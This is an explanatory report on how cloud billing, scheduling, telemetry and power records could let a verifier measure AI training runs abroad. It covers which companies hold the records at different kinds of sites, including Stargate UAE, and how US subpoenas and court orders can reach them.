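# Cloud Billing and Usage Records as Evidence of AI Training Abroad

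## What a cloud provider records when a model is trained abroad

Cloud providers are companies that rent out computers over a network. The largest, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google, run data centers in many countries and sell time on the machines to remote customers. Providers measure that time in order to charge for it, and they keep the measurements. When the machines contain accelerators, the chips built for AI calculations, the records show which account rented the chips, how many, in which country and for how many hours. That is much of what an outsider would want to know about a model trained on them, so a regulator, auditor or treaty body checking a claim about the model (a verifier, for short) can use billing and usage records as evidence.

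A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and it acquires its abilities during training. The computer passes a batch of example data through the model, measures the error in the output, adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce that error, and repeats the cycle for weeks or months. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number over the whole run is the training compute. (FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or cluster.) A single chip would take far too long to train a leading model, so developers spread the work over thousands of accelerator chips, which exchange partial results over a fast network throughout the run.

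Lawmakers base rules on the total compute used to train a model because it can be counted and is an early sign of what the model may be able to do. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) argued that the models of most concern are most likely to come from the largest training runs, and that providers can easily add up the compute because they already bill customers by the chip-hour. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as posing systemic risk, and its developer has extra duties, such as reporting serious incidents. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2023, but the government revoked the order in January 2025.

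The compute total is only a proxy for what a model can do. Better algorithms get the same result from less compute, as Egan and Heim acknowledged, and a developer can improve a model after the main run by training it further on a smaller data set. Ansari (2026) also objects, in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' self-reported figures, and that none has set up an independent technical check.

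A newer American rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, sets a limit based on computing capacity. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, said the rule was meant to keep companies from getting round chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that gives a company based in China or another listed country access to more than 12 million of total processing performance (TPP), the export-control measure of a chip's computing power. An Nvidia H100, a widely used accelerator, has a TPP of about 16,000, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 750 H100s. The limit depends on the number of chips, regardless of how many hours they are used.

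### Why a verifier turns to records

A verifier who doubts a developer's figure might want to inspect the data center. Ansari rates physical inspection as feasible today, and inspections of nuclear sites offer a precedent, but visits take a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Officials also may not search premises in another state without its consent, which the host government may have its own reasons to refuse. Even with consent, an inspector can count the accelerators in the building that day, but a customer who used them months earlier will already have copied out the finished model and handed the machines back.

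The provider's records can reach back to last spring, and a US or European provider normally holds at least some of them in its own group-wide systems. The idea of using such records for regulation took shape in 2023, when Microsoft and several researchers proposed that cloud companies check their customers' identities much as banks do. Egan and Heim developed this into a scheme in which a provider would keep a running total of each customer's compute and check more closely anyone approaching a set number of FLOP, without looking at the customer's code or data. They also warned that a developer could split a training run to avoid these checks, just as some customers of American banks began to split their deposits into smaller ones once banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000.

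*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what providers could technically do. The central step is estimating from a provider's own data how much compute a customer consumed, which the paper calls "compute accounting." It notes that a customer's total is an upper limit for any single run, because the customer may have divided the chips among several jobs.

### One rented cluster, from contract to invoice

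In a hypothetical case, a customer reserves 16,384 H100s for 90 days in a US provider's Malaysian region (a region is a group of data centers in one area that the provider sells as a unit). The cluster sizes in AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks expands to new regions* (2024) imply that AWS builds its large GPU machines with eight accelerators each. If this provider does the same, the customer has 2,048 machines. Over 90 days, or 2,160 hours, the reservation comes to 16,384 × 2,160 = 35,389,440 accelerator-hours, where an accelerator-hour is one chip reserved or used for one hour.

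Heim and colleagues estimated that 10^26 operations take around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% of their peak speed. The Malaysian cluster has a little over a quarter as many chips for the same period, so a single training run that used all of it would exceed the EU threshold but not the old American one. The cluster's TPP is about 262 million, nearly 22 times the limit in the November rule, which applies only if the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a listed country. The rule also requires a license to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, whether or not the customer comes from a listed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes an exclusion for qualifying recipients with US headquarters. The provider in the example might qualify, but the exporter would still have to report the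 transaction.

A deal of this size probably starts with a negotiated contract, because self-service reservations are much smaller. According to AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*, one reservation covers at most 64 machines, and one customer organization can hold at most 256 on any date, an eighth of the number in the example. The list of regions offering these reservations did not include Malaysia in September 2026. The example's term would not fit either, because reservations longer than 14 days run in whole weeks, up to 182 days, according to AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work*. A contract is useful to a verifier because it may record the cluster's size and the contracting company's name before any machine starts. Egan and Heim expected that in many cases the contract would state the total compute at the outset.

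The provider then allocates machines. AWS places the machines in a reserved block close together on one fast network, and the customer has to give the reservation's identifier when starting each one. The resulting scheduling record links the account to the reservation and the reservation to particular machines. Heim and colleagues note that the network layout belongs with this record, because two machines that cannot communicate inside the cluster are unlikely to be running the same training job.

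Once the machines are running, metering software logs their time, and the billing system turns the log into priced lines. AWS's *Create your Cost and Usage Report* lists columns in the customer's copy for the account that used a service, the start of the usage, the region and the cost. AWS's *Line item details* adds a field for the operation, which is RunInstances for a rented machine, and an optional field for the identifier of the individual machine.

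AWS's *Cost and Usage Report (CUR) 2.0* explains that the customer can choose hourly, daily or monthly lines and can include or leave out machine identifiers. For the Malaysian cluster, hourly lines for each machine would produce more than 4.4 million entries (2,048 machines × 2,160 hours), while monthly lines without identifiers might produce only a handful. A verifier who receives only the customer's copy could therefore get very little detail, even where the provider holds it.

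A cloud bill may not depend on use at all. AWS charges the full price of a reserved block up front and bills it within 12 hours of the purchase, which may be eight weeks before the first machine starts. If the Malaysian contract worked the same way, its invoice would be good evidence that someone bought 35,389,440 accelerator-hours, but not that they used them all, because the invoice would be the same if half of the chips had stood idle.

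Evidence of use comes from the monitoring that providers do alongside billing. Operators need to know the state of each machine and network switch to keep a cluster running well, and many also collect telemetry, which is automatic measurement of power draw, network traffic and chip activity. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and learned that they often already collect such data to understand what customers run and to tune their services. How much a provider can measure depends on how it rents out the hardware. On a bare-metal lease, the customer controls all the software on the machine, so the provider may have no program there to read the chip's counters, but it can still measure the electricity going into the machine and the traffic between machines.

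Only some of these steps take place in Malaysia, where the machines start and stop and the raw measurements of time, power and traffic originate. Accounts and bills tend to belong to the group as a whole. Most AWS services run separately in each region, but AWS's *Global services* describes a small set with a single point of control. The identity system, which governs who may do what in an account, has its controls in the us-east-1 region, in Northern Virginia, with working copies everywhere else. According to AWS re:Post's *Reducing control plane dependencies in us-east-1*, the controls for customer accounts and organizations are in the same place, and AWS gives a us-east-1 address for the interface to its billing data. That address suggests that staff in Virginia could pull a Malaysian customer's billing history without help from Malaysia, though it does not prove that every underlying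 record is stored in Virginia.

A provider's central systems do not always cover all of its regions. AWS divides its regions into partitions, each with its own identity system, and AWS's *Partitions* puts the regions in China and those for the US government outside the main commercial partition. A search of the commercial systems would therefore cover an ordinary region in Malaysia but could miss a region in China entirely. If a local partner or the developer itself runs the site, someone other than the cloud provider may hold the records from the start.

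Other providers may arrange their systems differently from AWS. Google and Microsoft both meter the data that enters and leaves their clusters, and researchers at both have published studies of the workloads in their own data centers, so there is little doubt that the usage data exists. But Heim and colleagues found that no major provider, including AWS, publishes exactly how it allocates, measures and invoices usage. A verifier cannot infer from AWS's layout where Microsoft or Google runs the equivalent systems, and has to ask.

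### Five layers of records

Heim and colleagues sorted the data into five categories and judged whether providers already collect each one and whether a customer could falsify or get around it. They drew on their interviews and on the privacy policies of six companies, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

| Layer | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Could a customer falsify or evade it? |
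|---|---|---|---|
| Customer information | Name, billing address, card data, IP addresses, times of access | Yes, widely | Yes, much of it |
| Billing data | Hardware configuration requested, hours of use | Yes, in order to bill | Very hard or impossible |
| Cluster data | Power consumption, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, by changing the workload, probably at a cost in speed |
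| Node data (one machine) | Activity of accelerator cores, use of memory bandwidth | Some providers do | Partly, by changing the workload, probably at a cost in speed |
| Workload content | Code, training data, settings of the run | No, by design | Not rated, since providers do not hold it |

Billing data is the layer of records that customers are least able to tamper with, because the provider generates it and has money at stake in getting it right. It is therefore strong evidence of the size of the Malaysian reservation. However, it does not show what the accelerators were used for. The billing lines would be identical whether the 35,389,440 accelerator-hours went to one training run or to answering chatbot queries.

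Customer information is the weakest of the five, although it bears on what a verifier may care about most, which is who the customer is. A customer can route its connection through another country or open the account in the name of a subsidiary. Heim and colleagues suggest applying the "enhanced due diligence" that banks use for risky clients, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on whoever ultimately owns the company. The effort is proportionate for a cluster of 16,384 chips because few customers ever rent so many.

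Cluster and node data help show what a customer is using accelerators for, because large training runs tend to keep them busy at a fairly constant rate and send little traffic to the outside world. A customer can disturb these patterns to hide a run, but doing so costs money. If it slowed the Malaysian cluster by a tenth, it would waste about 3.5 million accelerator-hours. It is unclear whether a determined developer would accept that loss. Detailed node measurements can also reveal something of the customer's own work, which the provider may have promised in its terms of service not to examine.

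The content of a workload would establish what the customer did, but providers do not normally see it. They look at customer code or data only with permission, to keep a cluster running, or when legally compelled. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing", which uses a protected area inside the chip, will one day let a customer prove one fact about a run, such as how much compute it used, without revealing anything else. Ansari reports that the versions built into accelerators do not yet work across many chips at once, so for now they could not cover a run on 16,384 chips.

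All the ratings in the table concern cheating by the customer. They do not cover a provider that alters or omits its own records, which is a real possibility when the customer is an affiliate, a company the provider has invested heavily in, or the provider's own AI laboratory.

Ansari's survey of April 2026 gives the most recent overall rating, sorting 20 mechanisms for governing AI through hardware on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Cloud metadata and billing records get the top grade, ahead of meters built into chips, which still need years of research. The grade is only partly independent, because Ansari reviewed published work without running tests, and the entry on billing records relies heavily on Heim and colleagues' own assessment. Ansari also notes that nobody has tested how accurate and complete cloud reporting is when parties are trying to defeat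 it.

The main limitation in Ansari's entry is that each provider's records cover only its own customers and machines. No system combines records across companies or covers hardware that a developer owns. Suppose the customer in Malaysia continued the same run for a further 90 days on a second cluster of the same size, rented from a different provider in another country. Each provider could hand over complete and honest records that covered only half of the run. Heim and colleagues' partial answer is to record the speed of the compute available to a customer as well as the total, because a customer renting at the rate of a reportable run stands out even if no single provider's total reaches the reporting threshold.

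## Finding out who operates the site and who holds its records

A verifier can reconstruct a training run split between providers only by asking the right companies, and the name on a data center does not reliably identify them. Up to five companies may be involved at one site. One owns the building, and another owns the accelerators. The operator runs the control software, which creates customer accounts, starts and stops machines, and meters their time. A seller signs the contract and sends the bill, and a user runs the work. At an ordinary hyperscaler site, the hyperscaler often fills every role except that of user.

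The operator matters most to a verifier because it runs the control software that produces the billing and scheduling records. The building's owner may not know which customers are using the machines, and the chips' owner may be a finance company that has never seen them. Heim and colleagues likewise focus on the legal entities that own and operate data centers rather than on the buildings.

American export law has also begun to cover operators. BIS had previously advised that export rules did not cover selling computing time, because the seller was not exporting anything. According to a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the November rule applies to anyone who possesses or is responsible for the hardware, including a data center operator that had no part in importing the chips. The firm questions whether BIS has statutory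 authority for the whole rule, so a court could still narrow it.

### Rented machines

The easiest case is a hyperscaler's own region, such as the one in the Malaysian example. *Design approach*, an AWS planning document for its European cloud, describes the company's regions as isolated from one another, with a few exceptions such as billing and account management. That fits AWS's use of a us-east-1 address for billing data, but it does not show where AWS keeps scheduling logs and telemetry.

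Hyperscalers also put their own machines in leased buildings. The landlord supplies space, cooling and electricity, and the hyperscaler runs everything else, so its billing and scheduling records are kept where they would be if it owned the building. But the landlord also has its own power readings. An eight-accelerator H100 machine draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so the 2,048 machines in the Malaysian cluster would need roughly 20 megawatts before cooling. A landlord that charges for power would have measured a load of that size, though it could not tell which account was using the machines. If several tenants share the building, the landlord's readings help only if it meters each tenant separately.

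When a provider leases bare-metal machines to one tenant, the tenant takes over part of the operator's role. The provider can record which machines it handed over and when, but the log of individual jobs is in the tenant's own scheduling software. If the customer in Malaysia had leased the same 16,384 accelerators for three years instead of 90 days, the lease would cover about 431 million accelerator-hours, and the provider's only record of that use might be 36 equal monthly invoices. A training run could have started and finished at any time in that period. To find it, the verifier would need the tenant's job logs or the provider's measurements of power and network traffic.

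Such a lease can also subject the tenant to export rules as though it had bought the chips. WilmerHale reports that BIS considers an older license requirement to apply already when a company from a listed country is the exclusive or primary remote user of a data center, with "primary" meaning that it uses more than half of the data center's total compute.

When a user buys through a reseller, the provider invoices the reseller and the reseller invoices the user, often at a different price and perhaps as part of a larger package. The provider still has the scheduling records and telemetry, but the account name on them may be the reseller's. A verifier therefore needs both sets of bills, and the accelerator-hours in them ought to match even if the prices differ. Some resellers sell to other resellers, which makes it harder to find the actual user.

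### Sovereign clouds and local partners

A sovereign cloud is a version of a cloud service designed to keep data, staff and control within one country or bloc. Providers use the term for different arrangements. AWS runs its European Sovereign Cloud itself, while several competing services put a European company in charge.

AWS opened its sovereign cloud with one region, in Brandenburg, Germany. The planning document describes a new partition with its own billing, account and identity systems on dedicated infrastructure in the EU. CIO Dive, a trade publication, reported at the launch that the billing system operates independently in Europe. Customers need a new account because ordinary AWS accounts do not work there. A search of AWS's global billing system would therefore miss records from the Brandenburg region, as it could miss records from China.

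AWS's document mentions billing but does not discuss usage metering separately. The European billing system must receive metered hours to work, but some measurements may also go elsewhere. AWS says that operational data such as internal system metrics may leave the EU for uses that include capacity management and performance monitoring. Engineers in the United States might therefore be able to see that a large block of accelerators in Brandenburg was busy, but not who had rented it. AWS does not say how detailed the exported metrics are. The labels that customers attach to their machines may contain project names, which would help a verifier abroad, but they stay in the EU unless the customer agrees otherwise.

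Different companies sell and run the service. AWS planned for one German company to employ the operating staff, another to own and run the infrastructure, and a third to hold security certificates, all under one holding company. Customers in the EU sign with Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL in Luxembourg. A verifier who relied on a customer's contract would look in Luxembourg, but the machine logs would be with the German companies, whose systems only staff in the EU can enter.

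In China, local companies operate American cloud services. Microsoft describes Azure in China as a physically separate instance that Shanghai Blue Cloud Technology operates and sells. Blue Cloud is a wholly owned subsidiary of Beijing 21Vianet Broadband Data Center, and customers sign with the Chinese company. Customers who buy through a partner sign one agreement with 21Vianet and a separate commercial contract with the partner, so the operator should still know who they are.

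Microsoft's *Intune operated by 21Vianet in China*, which covers a device-management service built on the Chinese version of Azure, explains the division of work more explicitly. Microsoft licenses the technology but does not operate the service, while 21Vianet runs the data centers and handles subscriptions, billing and support. A request to Microsoft's headquarters for a Chinese customer's usage records would therefore probably produce little. Microsoft may receive sales totals if its license fees depend on them, but it has not published the terms.

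AWS has a similar arrangement in China, where Sinnet operates its Beijing region and NWCD operates its Ningxia region. cloudonaut's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud (EUSC)*, a field report by AWS practitioners, contrasts the Chinese partition, which a third party operates, with the European one, which AWS operates itself. AWS's documentation groups both with its other partitions, so a verifier can't tell who runs a site just because it has its own partition.

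Some partners run licensed cloud software under their own names. Oracle sells Alloy to companies that want to become cloud providers, set their own prices and bill their own customers. In France, Capgemini and Orange own Bleu, which offers Microsoft's cloud services, and the defense company Thales controls S3NS, which uses Google's technology. SAP's subsidiary Delos Cloud offers Microsoft services to the German public sector. In all these cases, the partner is the first place to look for billing and scheduling records. The American vendor may still receive some technical data when it updates the software or helps fix a fault. How much depends on the support contract, which a verifier would have to request.

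### Developers that use their own machines

A developer that trains at its own site has no customer to bill. It will have purchase orders for the chips, electricity bills and its scheduler's logs, but outside companies may have no record of its accelerator-hours. Evidence then has to come from suppliers, the power company and the site itself.

A company that both sells cloud services and trains its own models is a less obvious case. Google, for example, develops the Gemini models and rents accelerators to customers through Google Cloud. When one of its own teams needs accelerators, Google allocates them internally and may charge the cost to the team's budget. Google has long used a scheduler named Borg to give internal teams quotas and assign machines to their jobs.

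When a company runs jobs on its own computers, its internal records can be more informative than an invoice. The scheduler may log the team and the name of the job, which a provider renting to an outside customer would not normally see. But no customer is paying, so nobody outside the company has a reason to dispute an error. The company may also set no internal price, or one that bears little relation to the hours used. A verifier should ask for the allocation logs, because the accounting entries may show only a transfer between budgets.

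Heim and colleagues anticipated that a company might describe its own training as internal use to stay outside a reporting scheme. They argue that the rules should cover such training anyway, and they count companies that supply computing power mainly to themselves, such as Meta, as compute providers. This affects many of the largest runs, since they observed in 2024 that the most advanced AI research was taking place at the hyperscalers or in partnership with them.

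When a developer and its cloud provider are separate companies under contract, they ought to have invoices or other records of what one supplied to the other, even if they work closely together. CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise*, a report from November 2026, includes Oracle's statement that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra at Oracle's campus in Abilene, Texas. If the campus had been abroad, Oracle would have been the first company to ask for these records. Oracle describes the campus as its own, but that does not show who owns the buildings or the chips.

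### Who holds what

The table lists where to ask first. Most entries are inferences from who runs the control software, and the contract for a particular site may differ. The entries for AWS's sovereign cloud and for Azure in China come mainly from what AWS and Microsoft have published.

| Arrangement | Billing | Scheduling | Telemetry | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler's own region | Hyperscaler, usually in group-wide systems | Hyperscaler, perhaps only in the region | Hyperscaler, perhaps only in the region | Hyperscaler and power company |
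| Hyperscaler in a leased building | Hyperscaler | Hyperscaler | Hyperscaler | Landlord, and hyperscaler for its own machines |
| Bare-metal lease to one tenant | Provider, often as a flat charge | Provider for machines, tenant for jobs | Tenant inside the machines, provider outside them | Provider or its landlord |
| Reseller | Provider for the reseller's bill, reseller for the user's | Provider | Provider | Provider or its landlord |
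| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Separate system in the EU | AWS's German companies | German companies, with some system metrics leaving the EU | German infrastructure company |
| Local company with a foreign brand (Azure and AWS in China) | Local company | Local company | Local company | Local company or its landlord |
| Partner with licensed software (Alloy, Bleu, Delos, S3NS) | Partner | Partner | Partner, with some data perhaps going to the vendor | Partner or its landlord |
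| Developer's own site | No invoices for use | Developer | Developer | Developer and power company |
| Cloud company training its own models | Internal allocation records | Same company | Same company | Same company or its landlord |

### Public documents and misleading signs

Large providers usually publish service terms that name the company a customer signs with, and some list the contracting company for each customer's country. These documents identify the seller but may not identify the site's operator, because the contracting company can depend on where the customer is rather than where the machines are. AWS, for example, assigns EU customers of its sovereign cloud to a Luxembourg company based on their location. A company with a billing address in Singapore could rent accelerators in Malaysia under a contract that doesn't show who runs the Malaysian site.

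Documentation is more useful for finding the operator. Microsoft names Blue Cloud on the page introducing the Chinese service, and AWS lists its partitions. If customers cannot use their ordinary account at the site and need a separate one, the provider's main billing system probably does not cover the site, whoever operates it.

Company filings can then show whether the operator belongs to the provider. Annual reports often list important subsidiaries, and national company registers list directors and sometimes shareholders. For the Chinese version of Azure, the ownership chain leads to 21Vianet, not Microsoft. However, filings rarely describe individual data centers, and a provider may report all its leases as a single total.

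Export documents can fill some of the gap. Since July 2026, US exporters have been able to ship advanced chips to certain recipients in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) without a license. In *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, a memo from the law firm Skadden, Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) advise exporters to check that the purchaser, the final recipient and every end user are on the approved list. The November rule gives exporters elsewhere a similar reason to check. According to WilmerHale, BIS will presume that an exporter knows of a violation if a foreign data center will not or cannot supply enough information to verify compliance. An exporter's file may therefore name the site's operator and main users. The file is not public, but a verifier can at least learn which exporter to ask.

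Brand is the most misleading sign of who operates a site. Azure in China carries Microsoft's name but is run by a Chinese company, while an Alloy partner may sell Oracle's technology under a name few people would connect with Oracle. Press releases are also unreliable, because they are written to announce a partnership and may use "build", "operate" and "partner" without making clear which company controls access to the machines.

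### Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE shows what a verifier can learn from public statements about a site that involves several companies. OpenAI announced it in May 2025 as the first foreign site of Stargate, its program for building AI data centers. G42, a technology group based in Abu Dhabi, is one of the partners.

A verifier has to distinguish Stargate UAE from the campus around it before working out which company does what. The campus was planned to have 5 gigawatts of data center capacity, of which Stargate UAE would take 1 gigawatt. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) says that G42 would build the campus and that it would be "operated in partnership with several US companies". This describes the whole campus and does not identify the operator of any one part. Commerce also said that the campus's computing resources were for US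 hyperscalers and approved cloud providers, so several companies could be selling computing there.

The campus may not be built as planned. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the country is replacing the single campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites after Iran named it as a target. Power supply is also an issue, since *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the full campus could use as much power as a quarter of current demand. If the project is spread over several sites, a verifier will have to classify each one, since a partner could run one while Oracle runs another. The November rule also counts computing power across "linked data centers" that share workloads, so the computing power of separate buildings may still be added together.

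G42 is the clearest candidate for the owner of the buildings. The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025) identifies Khazna Data Centres, which belongs to G42, as the site's developer. The developer may not be the owner, but Khazna is the obvious company to ask for power readings and construction records.

Ownership of the chips is less clear. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research group's data center directory, lists the owner as "G42 (likely)" and the user as OpenAI. In November 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, the type planned for Stargate UAE (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). G42 (2025) welcomed the decision and said it would speed up the project.

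The other candidate is Oracle. Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025) reported a month earlier, citing unnamed sources, that the US government had approved several billion dollars' worth of chips for American customers, including Oracle, to use in the UAE. The project's size suggests that G42's approval could not have covered it. A GB300 system needs roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, so the 200-megawatt first phase could hold about 100,000 chips, nearly three times what Commerce had authorized G42 to buy. Either other companies would own many of the chips, or G42 was counting on further approvals.

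Export licenses have since become less useful for settling the question, because every likely owner can now receive advanced chips without one. According to Global Sanctions' *US eases UAE export controls* (2026), the July rule removes the license requirement for G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight US companies, including OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft.

G42's legal status may also change. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), the official text of the rule, requires the two UAE-based companies to become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again for approval. Egan and colleagues give the date as 10 April, possibly because they counted 270 days from the rule's publication rather than from the day it took effect, four days earlier. By that spring, the same chips in the same building could have an American owner, which might change how a verifier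 obtains the owner's records.

The best evidence about the operator is the partners' joint release, SoftBank's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025), which describes a cluster "built by G42 and operated by OpenAI and Oracle". In it, Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the project pairs Oracle's cloud with "nation-scale sovereign infrastructure". The natural reading is that Oracle runs the cloud software and OpenAI runs its own jobs on top, much as on a bare-metal lease, but the release does not specify how they divide the work. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* lists the partners without naming an operator, and G42's release six months later describes the cluster as "being built by G42 for OpenAI" in partnership with Oracle and others.

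G42 may also hold some of the operating records. It says in its release that its compliance framework, the Regulated Technology Environment, will govern how the chips are used. The framework would presumably require logs of who has access to the machines, though G42 does not describe them.

None of these statements identifies the seller. If OpenAI rents from Oracle, the invoices may be in Oracle's group-wide billing system, as they would be for an ordinary Oracle region. If G42 owns the chips and charges OpenAI for them, the invoices will be in Abu Dhabi, even if Oracle's software does the metering. Only the contracts would show which arrangement applies, and therefore where to look for the records.

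The site's user is easier to identify, at least for now. The available statements suggest it is OpenAI. UAE agencies and companies that use OpenAI's models there would be its customers and would not rent the accelerators themselves. The companies' joint release emphasizes fast responses to queries, so a large cluster in Abu Dhabi would not by itself be evidence of training.

There may not be any usage to record yet. Epoch AI's entry, updated on 18 November 2026, shows no working capacity and projects 200 megawatts for December, with computing power equal to about 253,000 H100s. That would be more than 15 times the size of the Malaysian cluster. The forecast is shaky because the entry's latest high-resolution satellite image dates from November 2025, and Epoch AI relied partly on a comparison with a similar building in Ajman that was more than a year behind schedule.

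If a verifier had to investigate a run at Stargate UAE next year, it would first ask Oracle for billing records and machine assignments, and OpenAI for job logs. It should put the same billing questions to G42 at the same time, because Oracle could truthfully reply that it had never billed OpenAI for the site.

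## Demanding the records: subpoenas, court orders and their reach abroad

Oracle and G42 could ignore a verifier who merely wrote to ask for records. If the verifier worked for the US government, Oracle might even have to refuse, because the Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what a cloud company may give officials voluntarily. The act protects the customers of companies that carry messages or that store and process data for the public. Under the U.S. Code's *Voluntary Disclosure of Customer Communications Or Records*, such a company may not knowingly give customer records to a "governmental entity", so an official can't get the Malaysian customer's billing history just by asking.

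The U.S. Code lets a provider disclose customer records when the customer consents, when the provider has to protect its own rights or property, and in emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. A provider may also give records to anyone who is not a governmental entity, a term that covers federal, state and local agencies in the United States. A private auditor could therefore receive the records, and a treaty body or foreign regulator probably could too. However, the provider does not have to agree, and its contract with the customer or another country's privacy law may prevent disclosure.

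Renting accelerators to outside customers appears to count as processing data for the public. But a company that trains its own models on its own machines has no customers the Act would protect, so the government can use an ordinary subpoena to demand its allocation logs.

### What each American demand can reach

The Act separates the content of a customer's communications and files from records about the customer. Content includes the code, training data and finished model that a developer keeps on the provider's machines. The government normally needs a warrant for it, which requires showing a judge probable cause to believe a search will find evidence of a crime. The Act's text also allows a subpoena or court order for some stored content if the customer gets notice. But a federal appeals court held in 2010 that investigators need a warrant for e-mails, and the large providers have generally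 insisted on one for content since then.

A verifier measuring a training run mostly wants records, which are easier to get. The easiest are on a short list that an agency or grand jury can demand by subpoena, without asking a judge first. According to the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, the list consists of:

- the customer's name and address;
- telephone connection records, or records of session times and durations;
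- the length of service, including its start date, and the types of service used;
- the telephone number, account number or other identifier, including temporary network addresses;
- the means and source of payment, including card and bank account numbers.

For the Malaysian cluster, a subpoena would produce the contracting company's name, the date the account opened, the fact that the customer rented GPU machines, and the bank account used to pay. That could be enough to connect a shell company to its parent. It is unclear whether the subpoena would also produce the number of accelerators, because quantity is not on the list.

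An investigator could argue that each machine's run from start to stop is a "session". The provider would then have to list 2,048 sessions of 90 days each, and multiplying the number of sessions by eight accelerators per machine would give the size of the cluster. But the statute lists the term beside telephone records, which suggests that Congress meant a person logging in to a service. The argument appears to be untested, so a verifier should not rely on it.

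An agency doesn't have to show much to get a subpoena enforced. If the provider refuses to comply, a court will ask roughly whether the agency has authority over the subject, whether the records are relevant to its inquiry, and whether the demand is too broad. The harder requirement is a statute that lets the agency issue subpoenas. A government AI institute that works by voluntary agreement with developers would have to find another agency with that power.

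Unless the customer consents, the government needs a court order or a warrant to get the rest of the customer's records, including the billing lines that show quantities and hours. To get the order, it must offer "specific and articulable facts" showing reasonable grounds to believe that the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation. This standard is easier to meet than probable cause, but it still requires a suspected crime.

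That condition excludes much of what a verifier might want to investigate. Training a model with more than 10^26 operations is not in itself a federal crime, so investigators could not get an order just to check the size of a lawful run. Willfully breaching export rules is a crime, and so is knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency. Investigators might therefore be able to obtain the records of the 35,389,440 accelerator-hours in the Malaysian example if they had evidence that the customer was a front for a company in a listed country, but not if they only wanted to know how large the run had been.

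The government does not have to notify the customer when it obtains records, but the provider may do so unless a court forbids it. The provider can also ask the court to narrow an order that covers an unusually large volume of records or would be unduly burdensome. Billing data is unlikely to raise this problem, since even 4.4 million hourly lines make a manageable file, but telemetry could. Sampling the power draw of each of the 16,384 accelerators once a second would produce about 127 billion readings in 90 days. A request for the whole cluster's power at one-minute intervals would cover 129,600 readings over the same 90 days and would still show whether the machines were busy.

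An investigator should begin with a preservation request, which requires no judge and no evidence. The provider must then keep its existing records for 90 days, and the government can renew the request for another 90. This matters most for detailed telemetry, which a provider is likely to delete long before invoices. The request does not require the provider to record anything new, so it cannot fill a gap in the logs.

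### Whether telemetry is a customer record

Congress wrote the Act with telephone and e-mail companies in mind, and no court appears to have decided how it applies to records of an accelerator's power draw or activity. The Act covers any "record or other information pertaining to" a customer. A power reading from a rack of machines describes the provider's own equipment, and engineers collect it for maintenance. But if a scheduling record shows that one customer had the whole rack that week, the reading also describes what that customer was doing.

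If telemetry is a customer record, it is not among the records the Act lets the government obtain by subpoena, so the government needs a court order or warrant. If it is only an equipment record, the Act does not protect it, and an ordinary subpoena is enough. A customer might also argue that very detailed measurements, such as each chip's use of memory, reveal a model's design and are therefore content. This seems the weakest of the arguments, because the Act defines content in terms of the meaning of a communication, but the same data could still be a trade secret. An investigator who already has grounds for a court order should probably use it for telemetry too, which avoids most of the dispute.

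The US Constitution is less of an obstacle. The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches, but the Supreme Court has held that it generally does not protect information people voluntarily give a company, such as the numbers they dial. In the law journal article *Compute Monitoring*, Lu (2025) concludes by analogy that the amendment probably would not protect records of how much compute a customer bought, usage logs or details of which machines the customer received. Lu thinks encrypted training data would remain protected, and notes that courts have not settled how much privacy customers can expect in data they store in the cloud. Lu also warns that a provider might count as an agent of the government if a law forced it to inspect customer data it would not otherwise inspect. Asking for logs the provider already keeps for its own business avoids that problem.

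### Microsoft Ireland and the control test

For a site abroad, the government also has to show that the order reaches records in another country. The leading dispute began in December 2013, when federal agents obtained a warrant for a suspected drug trafficker's Microsoft e-mail account. Microsoft handed over its records about the customer, which it kept in the United States, but refused to retrieve the e-mails, which were in a data center in Dublin. A wholly owned Irish subsidiary ran the data center, but Microsoft's staff in the United States could retrieve the e-mails with the company's software.

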